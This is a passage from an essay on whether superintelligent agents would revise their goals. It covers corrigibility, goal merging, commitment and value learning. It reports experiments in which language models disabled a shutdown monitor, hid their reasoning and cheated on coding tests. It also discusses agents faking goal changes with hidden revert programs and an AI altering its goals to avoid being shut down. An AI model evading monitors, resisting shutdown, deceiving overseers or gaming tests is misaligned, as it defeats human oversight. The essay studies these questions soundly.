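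The lack of a sharp line between the AI's thread and other people's gives Petersen's argument little support. There is no sharp line between day and night either, but noon is still very different from midnight. The AI could accept that there is no sharp line and still give other people's goals less weight the further they are from its own. When goals conflict, it could also restore coherence by ignoring everyone's goals but its own. It would avoid that option only if it already gave other people's goals some weight, which is the part of ethics that Petersen needed to derive.

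His argument is more persuasive for an AI whose goal refers to its designers. If the AI wants to make whatever they *meant* by paperclips, it has a good reason to find out what they meant.

Petersen admits that a goal might be simple enough to need no learning, such as making clips of one exact alloy, shape and size, and that we would then still be in serious trouble. He also accepts that his argument combines several individually plausible claims that are less plausible together, and he puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 percent. An argument with six independent steps would give that result if each step were about 82 percent likely.

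### An agent that guesses at its goal

An agent could also treat its final goal as something to find out. Petersen describes a design by Bostrom that adapts a proposal from Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011). The agent gives each of many possible utility functions a probability of being correct, then scores every outcome by their probability-weighted average. A fixed rule, the "value criterion," determines what "correct" means. In one of Bostrom's examples, the correct values are the ones he has described in an envelope.

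Suppose an agent is sure that its envelope contains one of two words, "cubes" or "happiness." It starts out 80 percent confident in cubes, and it has to choose between building a factory and building a hospital:

| Plan | Score if the word is "cubes" | Score if the word is "happiness" | Expected score at 80% cubes | Expected score at 33% cubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | 10 | 0 | 8 | 3.3 |
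| Hospital | 2 | 10 | 3.6 | 7.3 |

At first, the factory is better. Then the agent watches the person who wrote the word walk past a pile of titanium to comfort a crying child. It thinks there was a 10 percent chance of seeing this if the word is "cubes" and an 80 percent chance if it is "happiness." To update its confidence, it multiplies each starting probability by the chance of what it saw:

cubes: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

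happiness: 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16

Since 0.08 is a third of the total, the agent is now about 33 percent confident in cubes, and it builds the hospital.

The agent has changed only its estimate, though an onlooker might think it had given up one final goal for another. All four scores in the second and third columns are the same as before, and so is the rule that the correct values are the ones in the envelope. According to Petersen, Bostrom likewise says of his own design that learning changes the AI's beliefs about the goal but not the goal itself.

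With its starting beliefs, the best this agent can expect is 8 points. If it could open the envelope first, it would always pick the right plan and get 10, so it should give up as much as 2 points to look. It really would make a small sacrifice to correct its goals, which Boy-Bird might find encouraging, but its own fixed rule determines which goal is correct. If the envelope contained the word "cubes," the agent would go back to building factories with complete confidence.

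The agent also can't learn a goal unless it considers that goal possible. It assigned zero probability to "humor," and since zero multiplied by anything is zero, no evidence can raise that probability. Similarly, an agent that gives jokes no weight won't give up anything for them. If the aliens thought there was even a one-in-a-million chance that the correct goal included humor, enough evidence could persuade them. But what counted as evidence would depend on their value criterion, which Boy-Bird doesn't know.

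Learning can also go wrong if the agent has a stake in the result. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) examines agents whose past values affect their willingness to learn new ones and may tempt them to manipulate the process. Suppose an agent wants cubes today and knows that tomorrow's lesson will make it want happiness instead. It should attend the lesson if it treats its desire for cubes as a guess about its true goal, but stay away if it simply wants cubes. Armstrong also describes an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem.

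An agent could also favor whichever goal is easiest to satisfy. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing." The agent adjusts its desires to match the world, whereas a wishful thinker believes that the world already matches their desires. The hedonistic chess agent did this when it set its utility to 1. An agent that cared about the word in the envelope wouldn't be tempted, because convincing itself that the word was an easy one wouldn't change the word.

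### Settling a conflict

An agent that knows its goals can still be unsure how to trade them off. Petersen tells the story of Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist who couldn't decide whether to leave Columbia for Harvard. When a colleague suggested that he apply his own theories, Raiffa supposedly objected that this decision was serious.

In fact, Raiffa and his wife scored the two jobs on ten objectives. Petersen makes up a smaller example with three. Harvard gets 7 for research, 8 for comfort and 4 for culture, while Columbia gets 5, 6 and 9. Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4.

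The calculation was easy once the Raiffas had their weights, but the weights had to come from outside it. They tested the result by committing to the decision in every way except formally and seeing how they slept for a week. They were checking the numbers against preferences they had but couldn't fully state.

A self-modifying agent could permanently resolve a conflict between its goals by changing the weight it gives each one. A meta-preference, such as a wish to be less torn between work and friends, can guide the change. Decision theory can represent this by scoring changes to the agent's utility function as well as outcomes in the world. The agent would still use its existing preferences to choose the new weights, but the result might be hard to predict.

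Suppose an agent gives 51 percent of its weight to adventure and 49 percent to calm. Each time it reviews itself, it finds the heavier value a little more appealing. It squares both weights and rescales them to total 100 percent. After five reviews, adventure has about 78 percent of the weight, and after seven it has more than 99 percent. If the agent had started with 49 percent on adventure and 51 percent on calm, it would have ended up caring almost entirely about calm.

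Yudkowsky and Soares think small twists in the early thoughts of a self-modifying AI could lead to very different final preferences. They know several people who trace their outlook on life to a particular thought they had on a particular day when they were five, six or seven, and who doubt they would have had it otherwise.

These memories are weak evidence, since people may exaggerate a moment that makes a good story. Small differences also don't have to grow. If the agent preferred a balanced life and moved both weights halfway toward 50 percent at each review, it would end up with nearly the same weights wherever it started. Whether early accidents matter therefore depends on the agent's meta-preferences, which accidents could also shape.

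Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI that modifies itself for long enough to reach a *reflective equilibrium*, a state where its core preferences change only slightly or not at all. An agent that cares only about adventure, or only about calm, could be in equilibrium and would then see nothing left to fix.

### Goals that include their own improvement

Some agents might never regard their goals as finished. One AI researcher has sketched a mathematical model of an agent whose goal has three parts. The agent should bring about something good, such as a world full of growth, joy and choice, create an improved version of its goal that keeps the spirit of the current one, and then fulfill the improved version. The new goal contains the same instructions, so the agent produces a long series of goals.

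The researcher asks whether the series of goals approaches a limit. The goal at the limit would contain itself as a part. Standard set theory rules this out, but a variant allows it, and he suggests a way to measure how far each goal is from the limit. He compares the series to drawing a Koch snowflake in stages, starting with a triangle and adding smaller and smaller triangles to its sides. The first few stages look quite different from one another, but the hundredth and the hundred-and-first are hard to tell apart.

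He tentatively concludes that an agent far along in the series could expect its goals to survive further revision more or less intact. He knows of no comparable reason to think that human-like goals at the start of the series would survive. A series can settle down far from where it began. The completed snowflake, for example, covers 60 percent more area than the original triangle.

The model is a sketch, and he hasn't proved that the series of goals converges. Shrinking changes alone wouldn't guarantee it. Changes of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. If each change were instead half the size of the one before, starting at 1, the total would never exceed 2.

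In this model, the agent judges each new goal by the spirit of its present one, but each version of the agent interprets that spirit for itself. If the aliens started with a goal like this and a slight fondness for surprise, they might well come to value humor after many revisions, but they might also decide that the spirit of their goal was to surprise their neighbors with asteroid strikes.

### Goals that other people can change

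So far, each agent has chosen its own revisions. People who build AI would often prefer to choose the revisions themselves, because they may have given it the wrong goal. They want the AI to be *corrigible*, meaning that its goal gives it no reason to resist changes that people make through designated channels.

Hudson's *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) describes a way to turn almost any goal into a corrigible one. Suppose an agent must cross a grid to reach a target. It has to pass a tile that sometimes sends it a shutdown request, but it could first take a detour to press a button that disables these requests. If the designer penalizes the agent for refusing requests, it has a reason to press the button. If the designer rewards it for accepting them, it has a reason to wait at the tile until it gets one.

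The transformation has three parts:

1. The agent gets the ability to refuse any update at no cost, so it no longer has a reason to take a detour.
2. The agent gets its reward for an action when it selects the action, and it doesn't care about later rewards. The reward is the agent's own prediction of how well that action would serve the original goal *if it refused all updates*, even when it actually accepts them.
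3. It gets a small bonus for accepting.

With made-up numbers and a bonus of 0.1, the scores might look like this:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

With its original goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. With the transformed goal, it takes the same path but accepts shutdown. Hudson proves that, until someone first requests an update, the transformed agent does as well by the original goal as the untransformed agent would. The proof assumes that the environment responds to the agent's actions, not its goal. It also doesn't cover agents that value keeping their goal for its own sake, much as the theorems of Everitt and colleagues didn't cover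 an alien's wish to be funny.

Hudson also described a transformed goal to three language models. The models had to write code that passed tests, which they could do only by cheating. Hudson warned them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected that they were planning to cheat. When the models were just given the goal of passing the tests and knew they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73 percent of the time. With the transformed goal, the rate fell to 1 percent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 percent to almost none.

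The models still tried to cheat about 92 percent of the time, so the new goal made them easier to stop but no more honest. The experiment changed only the models' instructions. Hudson expects a more robust effect from applying the transformation in training, but has not yet tested this on language models.

A corrigible cube maximizer would let Boy-Bird give it a sense of humor if he controlled the designated channel. It would accept the change because its goal already includes a bonus for accepting updates, not because humor takes few resources. It would also let him replace its goal of making cubes entirely. If someone who loved nests of nine stones took over the channel, it would accept that goal too. Hudson warns that updates could replace a goal that benefits society with one that serves a few private interests, so it matters who is allowed to send them.

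In this case, an outside standard determines the agent's new goal, but only because the agent already prefers to defer to it. An ordinary cube maximizer wouldn't apply the transformation to itself if it expected people to use the channel to reduce the number of cubes. Someone else would have to give it the preference to defer.

### Learning to love music

The hardest case for Girl-Bird comes from the philosopher Agnes Callard's book *Aspiration* (2018), which discusses people who work to care about something they don't yet care about and only partly understand.

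Callard's main example is a student in a music appreciation class, whom Katsafanas (2019) calls Jane in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*. Her classmate Brad only wants a good grade. Jane would like one too, but she wouldn't take an easy route to it if that brought her no closer to loving music for its own sake. She doesn't love it yet, and may have to promise herself chocolate to get through a symphony. She also can't say to her own satisfaction what she hopes to get out of the class.

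Callard thinks Jane has a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. One part of it, such as the chocolate or the grade, appeals to Jane as she is now. The other part is the value of music, which Jane will fully see only if she succeeds. Hartman, in a review of *Aspiration*, explains that Jane's choice would be irrational under ordinary decision theory, because another course, perhaps in psychology, would satisfy her current desires much better. Callard concludes that decision theory doesn't cover every kind of rationality.

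Callard (2016), in *Proleptic Reasons*, argues that learning to value something new isn't a way to satisfy values one already has, so the reasons for doing it are not internal reasons of the kind Williams described. If she is right, existing preferences may not fully determine which new goals an agent adopts. Jane's new goal depends partly on the music itself, as far as she can hear what is good about it.

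Hartman describes a dilemma that Callard tries to escape. If Jane's new value follows from her old ones, it isn't really new. If it doesn't, she seems to have acquired it by accident. Callard answers that Jane can have a partial grasp of the value and improve that grasp through her own efforts.

Girl-Bird would probably say that Jane already wants to grow, perhaps to become more cultivated, and chose music as a way to do it. This could explain why she enrolled, but learning to love paintings might satisfy the same wish. Nor does the wish explain how Jane can tell, halfway through the term, whether she is starting to appreciate music or just getting used to it, since she has to judge that by what she has begun to hear.

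Katsafanas has a better explanation, based on his own experience of running. He used to detest it, but he liked being outside, clearing his mind and facing a challenge, so he tried to make himself enjoy it. Running gradually became easier, and he discovered pleasures he hadn't known about, such as keeping going in spite of pain. Eventually he came to love running for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons to continue at each stage, although the reasons changed. He thinks Jane could be the same. She might not know exactly what is valuable about music, but she can see that people she respects love it, and she can want to understand why.

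This seems enough to explain what Jane does without positing a new kind of reason. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, another critical review, objects that Callard's aspirants have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no actual desire to engage in them. Real music students usually enjoy at least a few bars of what they hear.

Even so, Girl-Bird should accept from Callard that an agent's existing preferences can lead it to a goal it could not have specified in advance. Katsafanas's earlier desires led him to start running, but they didn't include the pleasure of persisting through pain, and he couldn't have described that pleasure before he felt it. An agent's existing preferences determine whether it begins and what can influence it along the way, but they don't have to contain an early version of the final goal.

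An agent might come to hold new values without wishing to grow. According to Hartman, Callard thinks aspiration begins before people have any control over it, when something in their surroundings puts them in touch with a new value. For example, a child may hear her father play the piano every evening long before she thinks about improving herself. Brad could also come to love music by accident, despite taking the class only for the grade. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of people who drive to the same grocery store a hundred times and become attached to the route. They started driving it only to get groceries, but later they would miss it for its own sake.

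The cube maximizer is unlikely to begin in either way, because music would appeal to none of its motives. If it noticed that it shared Brad's tendency to grow fond of things, it would want to remove that tendency before it led to fewer cubes.

Boy-Bird's aliens could be more like Brad, since evolution may have given them minds in which habits turn into attachments. They might also be more like Jane, if they had a faint sense that there was something worthwhile in jokes. Callard holds that people can aspire only to good values, so nobody can aspire to be a gangster. But this restricts only what she counts as aspiration, so it doesn't favor kindness over cruelty. Someone could still train himself to enjoy frightening people, using chocolate as a reward.

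## When taking on a new goal serves the old ones

Some new goals might lead to more cubes, though loving music wouldn't. A cube maximizer that enjoyed learning for its own sake might discover a better way to refine titanium, and one that truly cared about keeping its promises might find more trading partners. The maximizer would then have a reason to adopt such a goal as a way to make more cubes, and Boy-Bird would get something he hoped for without changing anyone's standards.

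### Would an agent give itself curiosity?

An agent that never investigated anything would miss better ores, approaching rivals and many of its own mistakes. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence without curiosity still wouldn't need to add a delight in discovery to its goals, because it could investigate things when it calculated that the answer was likely to be useful. They agree that it would do so if its only alternative were to take no interest in learning.

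Bostrom explains that the value of a piece of information is the expected value of the best decision an agent could make with it, minus the expected value of the best decision the agent could make without it. Suppose the cube maximizer has time to mine only one of two asteroids. The gray one will certainly yield 100 cubes. The red one has a 20 percent chance of yielding 300 cubes and otherwise yields none, for an average of 60. Without more information, the agent should mine the gray one and get 100.

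Now suppose it can first send a probe to find out what the red asteroid contains. If the probe finds titanium, the agent gets 300 cubes, and if not, it mines the gray asteroid as before. Its expected total is

0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140

The information is worth 40 cubes. If the probe uses enough metal to make 10 cubes, the agent will send it, even though it isn't curious about red asteroids. If the chance of titanium were only 2 percent, the expected total would be 0.02 × 300 + 0.98 × 100 = 104 cubes. The information would then be worth only 4 cubes, and the agent would not send the probe.

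Curiosity wouldn't improve either decision. Suppose the agent valued each discovery as much as 20 cubes, on top of its usefulness. It would still send the probe in the first case, but it would also send the one in the second, which uses 10 cubes to gain information worth 4, a loss of 6 cubes on average. As long as the agent calculates accurately, curiosity either makes no difference or leaves it with fewer cubes.

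Some discoveries are hard to foresee, though. A person might dig at an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could notice how often such exploration has proved useful and plan for it. It might always investigate a strange squawking in the bathroom, but investigate discolored soil only when digging is easy. They also doubt that human curiosity is especially well tuned. People were long satisfied with the story that an angry Thor throws lightning bolts, and many students are bored by the far more useful mathematics of real lightning.

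They compare curiosity to a pill that would make a person feel delighted whenever they opened a car door. The pill wouldn't make the person better at buying groceries, and might make them worse if they stood in the driveway opening and closing the door. An agent that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would have as little use for a pill that made it curious.

### When a built-in drive might be better

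This reasoning assumes that the calculation takes little effort, which may not be true. Suppose the cube maximizer passes many discolored asteroids. One in ten holds something worth 40 cubes to know about, and a quick probe uses up 1 cube. If the agent probes them all, it gains an average of 0.1 × 40 − 1, or 3 cubes, per asteroid. If it could tell in advance which ones were worth probing, it would gain 0.1 × (40 − 1), or 3.9. But if working this out took 5 cubes' worth of energy each time, it would lose 1.1 cubes per asteroid, so it should probe them all without doing the calculation.

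The agent can treat this as a rule of thumb, following it because it leads to more cubes and dropping it if probing asteroids stops being worthwhile. It would need a *final* goal of probing asteroids only if even an occasional review of the rule used more resources than it saved. That may well be true of a raccoon, which can't calculate the value of information and has to rely on an urge to fiddle with sealed containers, but it is less plausible for an agent that can rewrite its own code and run a solar system.

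Yudkowsky and Soares allow that training might give an AI exploratory instincts, but they doubt that these would closely resemble human curiosity. An agent that adopted such an instinct for efficiency would choose a version that suited its work. The cube maximizer might come to like discolored asteroids, for example, but that would not make it enjoy poetry.

### Boredom and the endless cheesecake

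Boredom seems useful for a similar reason. It stops people from repeating themselves forever and missing something better. An agent without boredom can weigh trying new options to learn how good they are (exploring) against using the best option it knows (exploiting). The textbook example is a row of levers that pay out different amounts, with too little time to pull them all. A good strategy is to try some, learn how much the payouts vary, and then keep pulling the best of those.

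Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake and can't work out the best recipe without trying some. If it had a billion galaxies, it might use up one of them over its first million years by sampling every plausible kind, never the same one twice. Once it no longer expected a noticeable improvement, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and eat that kind until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care.

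The galaxy the agent uses for sampling is a billionth of its resources, so if the sampling makes the rest of the cheesecake better by even one part in a million, the agent gains about a thousand times what it used. Boy-Bird could point out that the agent does devote a tiny fraction of its resources to variety, but it does so only to find better cheesecake, and it stops when variety no longer helps. If new ingredients kept appearing, the agent should keep exploring a little, but it still wouldn't have to enjoy novelty.

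*Won't it realize that its goals are boring?* points out that even an agent that happened to have a sense of boredom from the start wouldn't be bored by the same things as a human. It could find cubes endlessly absorbing and jokes tedious.

Yudkowsky and Soares extend the argument to honor, friendship and most other parts of human psychology, which they regard as human ways of achieving things that an agent could achieve more efficiently by other means. This seems right about humor, if only because scientists still disagree about how it helped our ancestors. It is less obviously right about honor and friendship, because a friend or business partner may care a great deal about the agent's motives, whereas an asteroid yields the same titanium whether the agent probes it out of curiosity or calculation.

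### Promises from an agent that only calculates

Suppose a trader has 100 units of titanium but no machinery, and the cube maximizer can double any titanium it receives. The maximizer offers to take the 100 units, return 120 and turn the other 80 into cubes. Both would gain, but once the maximizer has 200 units, it can make 120 more cubes by breaking its promise. The trader foresees this and keeps the titanium, so the maximizer gets nothing.

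The maximizer could solve the problem by adding a goal. If it visibly changed its utility function so that breaking a promise counted the same as losing 1,000 cubes, it would return the 120 units. The trader could then safely hand over the titanium, and the maximizer would make 80 cubes instead of none. The new goal makes it give up 120 cubes when the units are due, but adding it still serves the old goal because the trader would not make the deal otherwise.

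Economists call this arrangement the trust game. Matthijs van Veelen describes it in *The key to the evolution of morality was in Robert Frank's book* (2021), a blog post about *Passions Within Reason* (1988). In that book, the economist Robert Frank argued that human emotions serve as commitments. Collins (2012) explains in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason* that guilt can stop people from cheating when they would gain from it, and anger can make them punish a cheat even when they lose more than they gain by doing so.

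Frank had already asked what tastes a self-interested person would choose. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he noted that a blush can give away a lie and cause great embarrassment at the time, but someone known to blush can have a great advantage when people need to trust each other.

Experiments offer some support for the idea. In *The Emotional Moves of a Rational Actor*, Reed and DeScioli (2017) review several of their own studies. In one, pairs of people talked before playing a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. People who smiled more were more likely to cooperate. However, their partners were not reliably more likely to cooperate in return, perhaps because they didn't believe the smiles or saw a chance to take advantage.

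In another study, one player proposed how to split a dollar, and the other could accept the offer or reject it, leaving both with nothing. The second player was an actress, who sent a demand and a short video of her face before the proposal. When she demanded 70 percent, people offered her more if she looked angry than if she looked neutral. Her expression made no difference when she demanded half, which was already believable. This suggests that anger can make a doubtful threat credible. But the actress was following a script, and the more easily people can fake an angry face, the less persuasive it should be.

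Frank's theory has also been criticized for its game theory. *Emotions as strategic signals* argues that it depends on a version of "constrained maximization," the philosopher David Gauthier's idea that it can be rational not to betray others who would also hold back. That idea has itself met severe objections. Whether or not Frank's theory is right about people, a self-modifying agent is better placed to use his strategy. People can't simply decide to become blushers, but such an agent could give itself a conscience on purpose and perhaps let others read its code.

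The strategy also favors unpleasant goals. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment*, use commitment to explain anger and vengefulness as well as honesty and sincerity. The cube maximizer might add a love of revenge, which would scare off attackers, for the same reason it would add a love of keeping promises.

### Four exceptions and three conditions

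The cube maximizer's new attachment to promises is an example of what Bostrom calls social signaling, one of his exceptions to goal preservation. Another is social preferences, where others simply care what the agent wants. For example, birds might give titanium to any alien that learned to love 13-stone nests. An agent might also have a preference about its own goals, such as a wish to be moved by compassion. Or it might delete part of its utility function to save storage, if that part is very unlikely to matter.

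Saving storage space gives an agent a reason to remove goals, not to add them, and a pure cube maximizer has no wish to be compassionate. If it adds a goal, it therefore probably does so because of other agents.

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) develop this possibility in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*. They describe an AI that wants only paperclips and whose programmers fear it and might turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but it realizes it would break the promise once it was safe, and that they probably know this. So it changes its goals to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, because it will make more paperclips that way than if they turn it off. Later it worries that everyone else will fear it too, so it divides the weight equally among paperclips, the programmers and humanity.

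Miller and colleagues think that three conditions will account for most such changes:

1. The agent expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes that function.
2. It cares how other agents will treat it.
3. Other agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

They think the first condition is probably necessary and sufficient, but they expect it to hold only when the other two do. An agent that quickly became the most powerful thing in its surroundings would fail the second, since it would not need to please anyone. An agent would also gain nothing by changing its goals if nobody could tell that it had.

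Miller and colleagues added "Strong" to the title of an earlier version, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, after a referee worried that people would use the paper to dismiss the risks of AI. The strong thesis they dispute, unlike Arbital's, holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence *in any environment*. If they are right, a smart enough cube maximizer that lives among wary neighbors may not remain a pure cube maximizer. It could remain one if it lived alone or had no serious rivals, so their argument doesn't refute the basic point about possible minds.

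### Could the agent just act as if it had changed?

Another referee questioned the first condition, asking why the AI wouldn't keep its old goal and just behave like an agent with different goals if that behavior would produce more paperclips. Miller and colleagues answered that changing the goal can itself be part of the best behavior. They imagine a villain with a gun and a scanner that reads utility functions, who will shoot the agent and destroy everything it values unless it changes what it wants. The referee accepted the example but doubted that it proved anything general.

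The first referee suggested that an agent could get many of the benefits without new goals by following "updateless" decision theory, which means sticking to the plan it would have wanted to commit to in advance. In the trust game, such an agent would return the 120 units because the best plan included returning them, even though it cares only about cubes. The referee thought agents would probably prefer this to changing their goals. Miller and colleagues chose not to address the issue.

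This objection is serious because the trader needs to know only that the maximizer will pay, not that it will enjoy paying. But the trader would still have to verify how the maximizer makes decisions, which might sometimes be harder than checking what it wants.

Bostrom makes a similar point about an agent that treats its own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere will choose. Such an agent might adopt the goal of helping the others, because doing so would be evidence that they had adopted the goal of helping it. But it could get an equivalent result by acting at each moment as if it had that goal.

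Pretending to change its goals would be even better for the agent, if no one could detect it. Miller and colleagues suggest that the agent might really change its goals but hide a program that would later change them back. Its partners would look for evidence that is hard to fake. So would the agent itself, because once it had the new goals, it would want to find and delete any such program. These precautions take resources and make the change less worthwhile.

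### Which goals would others reward?

When other agents make a new goal worth adding, it is often not one an outsider would choose, and even adding honesty as a goal can be a mistake. Miller and colleagues describe an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone and destroys a weak one, but only raids the fields if it can't tell which it is facing.

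Suppose the AI loses 10 units of utility from a raid and 100 from losing the castle. If everyone knows the AI can't lie, it will announce that the castle is strong whenever this is true, so others can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. It then loses the castle half the time, for an average loss of 50. If everyone knows it *can* lie, nobody believes its announcements, and it is raided every time but loses only 10, so this AI shouldn't make itself perfectly honest.

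The agent might want to become stubborn instead. If two agents have to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that would visibly hate to receive less than $80 will probably get $80. But if both felt that way, they would both get nothing.

If the cube maximizer expects to meet enemies, it could give itself a visible horror of green cubes. Its enemies would then make green cubes to torment it, and these would count as a success by its original goal. Miller and colleagues describe this strategy with paperclips. A person who later discovered the horror might take it for a flaw, though the agent had added it to get more of what it originally wanted.

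### Wealth makes these additions less likely

Boy-Bird predicts that agents will add goals once they are rich. But wealth may make an agent less likely to add goals to win other agents' cooperation. The cube maximizer changed its goals in the trust game because it needed the trader's titanium. If it owned every asteroid in the solar system, it could ignore the trader and would no longer have that reason to change its goals.

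In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on his site Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro gives examples of agents in weak positions. One that had become very poor might accept payment to change its goals to promote a marketer's products. An agent that had lost a war would rather accept a change that preserved some of its goals than be completely destroyed.

Miller and colleagues also consider many AIs with the same technology competing for barely enough resources to survive. Suppose the AIs meet in pairs each day, and those whose goals put more weight on winning over partners get more resources. An AI that put 50 percent of its weight on this would lose out to one that put 51 percent on it. If the AIs couldn't agree on a limit, the survivors would eventually put almost all their weight on it, and they might all come to have nearly the same goals.

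The referee who raised updateless decision theory noticed a tension, since the AIs should find it easier to cooperate and stop the race as they became more alike. Miller and colleagues agreed that this was possible where the AIs had come to share a goal, but said they would still conflict over goals such as each AI's own survival. They present the convergence only as a possibility.

If it did happen, the agents that took on the most new goals would give up nearly everything they had originally wanted, whereas Boy-Bird's aliens would give up only a small fraction of their wealth.

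### Two agents that merge their goals

Two agents can also make a deal by adopting the same goal, built from both of their old ones. Suppose the cube maximizer has a neighbor whose only final goal is as many jokes as possible. They could both change their utility function to

w × cubes + (1 − w) × jokes

where w is the weight on cubes, between 0 and 1. Neither would then have to watch the other for signs of cheating, because they would want the same thing.

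Suppose a cube maximizer and a joke maximizer share 120 asteroids. Forty are rich in titanium, and each can become 10 cubes or 2 jokes. Forty are rich in carbon, and each can become 2 cubes or 10 jokes. The other forty are mixed, and each can become 6 cubes or 6 jokes. If each agent owns half of every kind and works alone, the cube maximizer makes 360 cubes and the joke maximizer makes 360 jokes.

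After they merge their goals, they put each asteroid to whichever use scores higher. A titanium-rich asteroid becomes cubes if 10w is more than 2(1 − w), meaning w is above 1/6. The same calculation gives a threshold of 1/2 for the mixed asteroids and 5/6 for the carbon-rich ones.

| Weight on cubes | Cubes | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/6 | 0 | 720 |
| Between 1/6 and 1/2 | 400 | 640 |
| Between 1/2 and 5/6 | 640 | 400 |
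| Above 5/6 | 720 | 0 |

Either of the middle rows is better for both agents than working alone, even by their original goals. The cube maximizer would prefer the row with 640 cubes, and its neighbor would prefer the one with 640 jokes. They might compromise on a weight of exactly 1/2, which leaves them indifferent about the mixed asteroids, and agree to divide those evenly. Each would then get 520 of what it originally wanted.

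They could do just as well by swapping asteroids, if each could trust the other to deliver. Merging their goals is more useful when the deal will take centuries and either side could back out.

The weights depend on how well each agent could do without a deal. Suppose the cube maximizer owns three quarters of every kind of asteroid. It can make 540 cubes alone, and its neighbor can make 180 jokes. The cube maximizer would now reject a weight below 1/2, because that would leave it with only 400 cubes. Both agents would still accept a weight between 1/2 and 5/6.

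If the neighbor owns only a twentieth of the asteroids, the agents can make 684 cubes and 36 jokes by working separately. They could still agree to give cubes a weight of exactly 5/6 and use ten of the carbon-rich asteroids for jokes, which would give them 700 cubes and 100 jokes. The cube maximizer's goals would still include jokes, but with a weight of only 1/6.

If the neighbor owns nothing, the cube maximizer can make 720 cubes alone. Every asteroid it used for jokes would leave it with fewer cubes, and its neighbor would have nothing to give in return. Any weight on jokes that led the maximizer to make even one would therefore leave it worse off by its original goal.

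An agent can also bargain by threatening harm. A neighbor with no asteroids but a fleet of warships might get another agent to give jokes some weight by threatening to blow up the mines. Miller and colleagues expect agents to protect themselves by changing their goals so that they hate giving in to blackmail. But blackmail would be hard to define for this purpose, because ordinary trade also involves withholding something until a demand is met, as when a barista won't hand over a coffee unless the customer pays.

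### Keeping a place in the merged goal

An agent that agrees to merge its goal with another's can later agree to give up its original goal. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximizer and a thumbtack maximizer that merge their goals with equal weight. They then meet a stronger AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its goals. They agree because, under their merged goal, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximizer ends up hating paperclips after two changes, each of which made sense under the goal it had at the time.

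It could have prevented this by adding a rule to the merged goal against accepting any change that was worse by its *original* goal. But the thumbtack maximizer might then have trusted it less, since the rule could also make it easier to abandon thumbtacks later.

In better circumstances, merging may keep goals from disappearing. When the cube maximizer gives up some of its weight on cubes, its partner adds some, so the total weight that agents place on cubes may stay roughly the same. Miller and colleagues call this the conservation of preferences. The referee who proposed the idea used it to warn that if humans build a misaligned AI, it will replace them in later negotiations, and what they care about may never become part of the deal.

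Boy-Bird's aliens could therefore come to value correct nests to serve their own goals, if the birds had something the aliens wanted and could tell that the change was real. If the birds had nothing to offer and no way to do harm, the aliens would have no reason of this kind to care about nests, even if caring meant giving up only a single pile of 13 stones.

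## What people and present-day AI systems show

People are the only agents known to revise their own values after reflection, though they do it slowly and can't edit their brains directly. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, can now answer questions about changing their values and rewrite some of the instructions they run on. Both offer some evidence about where a wish for new values comes from, though neither is much like the spacefaring aliens in the birds' argument.

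### What evolution selected people for

People who learn that natural selection favored whoever left the most copies of their genes rarely decide that they have been neglecting their true goal. In the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that evolution didn't make people put their genes first, or even want to. When people try to improve themselves, they go by what already seems beautiful or ugly to them.

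The comparison also works for small additions, which is what Boy-Bird has in mind. A man who wanted more descendants wouldn't have to give up his job and his friends. He could spend a few afternoons at a sperm bank, which might even pay him, and perhaps have several more genetic children. That would spread his genes much further for little effort. Yet few men do it, and those who do probably want the money or hope to help someone have a child. Most people don't value the number of copies of their genes for its own sake, so even the offer of payment doesn't tempt them.

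The comparison is limited because evolution has no wishes and people can't switch on a desire to spread their genes. Their behavior therefore doesn't prove what they would do if they could. But probably few people would take a pill that gave them this desire, just as few would pay even a dollar to start caring whether the number of stones in a pile is prime.

Boy-Bird could answer that people reject gene propagation because it isn't worth wanting, whereas kindness is. But people judge this by their current values, and aliens could likewise judge by theirs that jokes aren't worth wanting.

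He might also hope that people would become kinder if they were smarter and had more control over themselves. Elsewhere in the resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a serial killer who became more intelligent and disciplined would probably be more dangerous. They compare drug addiction to a spiral of self-modifications that some people never want to reverse. They accept that wiser people who are torn between spite and harmony may tend to choose harmony, but these people already wanted harmony. An AI might have to resolve a conflict between two drives that no human has, and the outcome might depend on a third strange drive.

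### Strangers, slaves and animals

People have come to care about those they once ignored. Yudkowsky and Soares describe people who first asked why slavery should matter to them, since the slaves didn't belong to their tribe, and later decided that it did. They think these people changed whom they ultimately cared about, not just their strategy.

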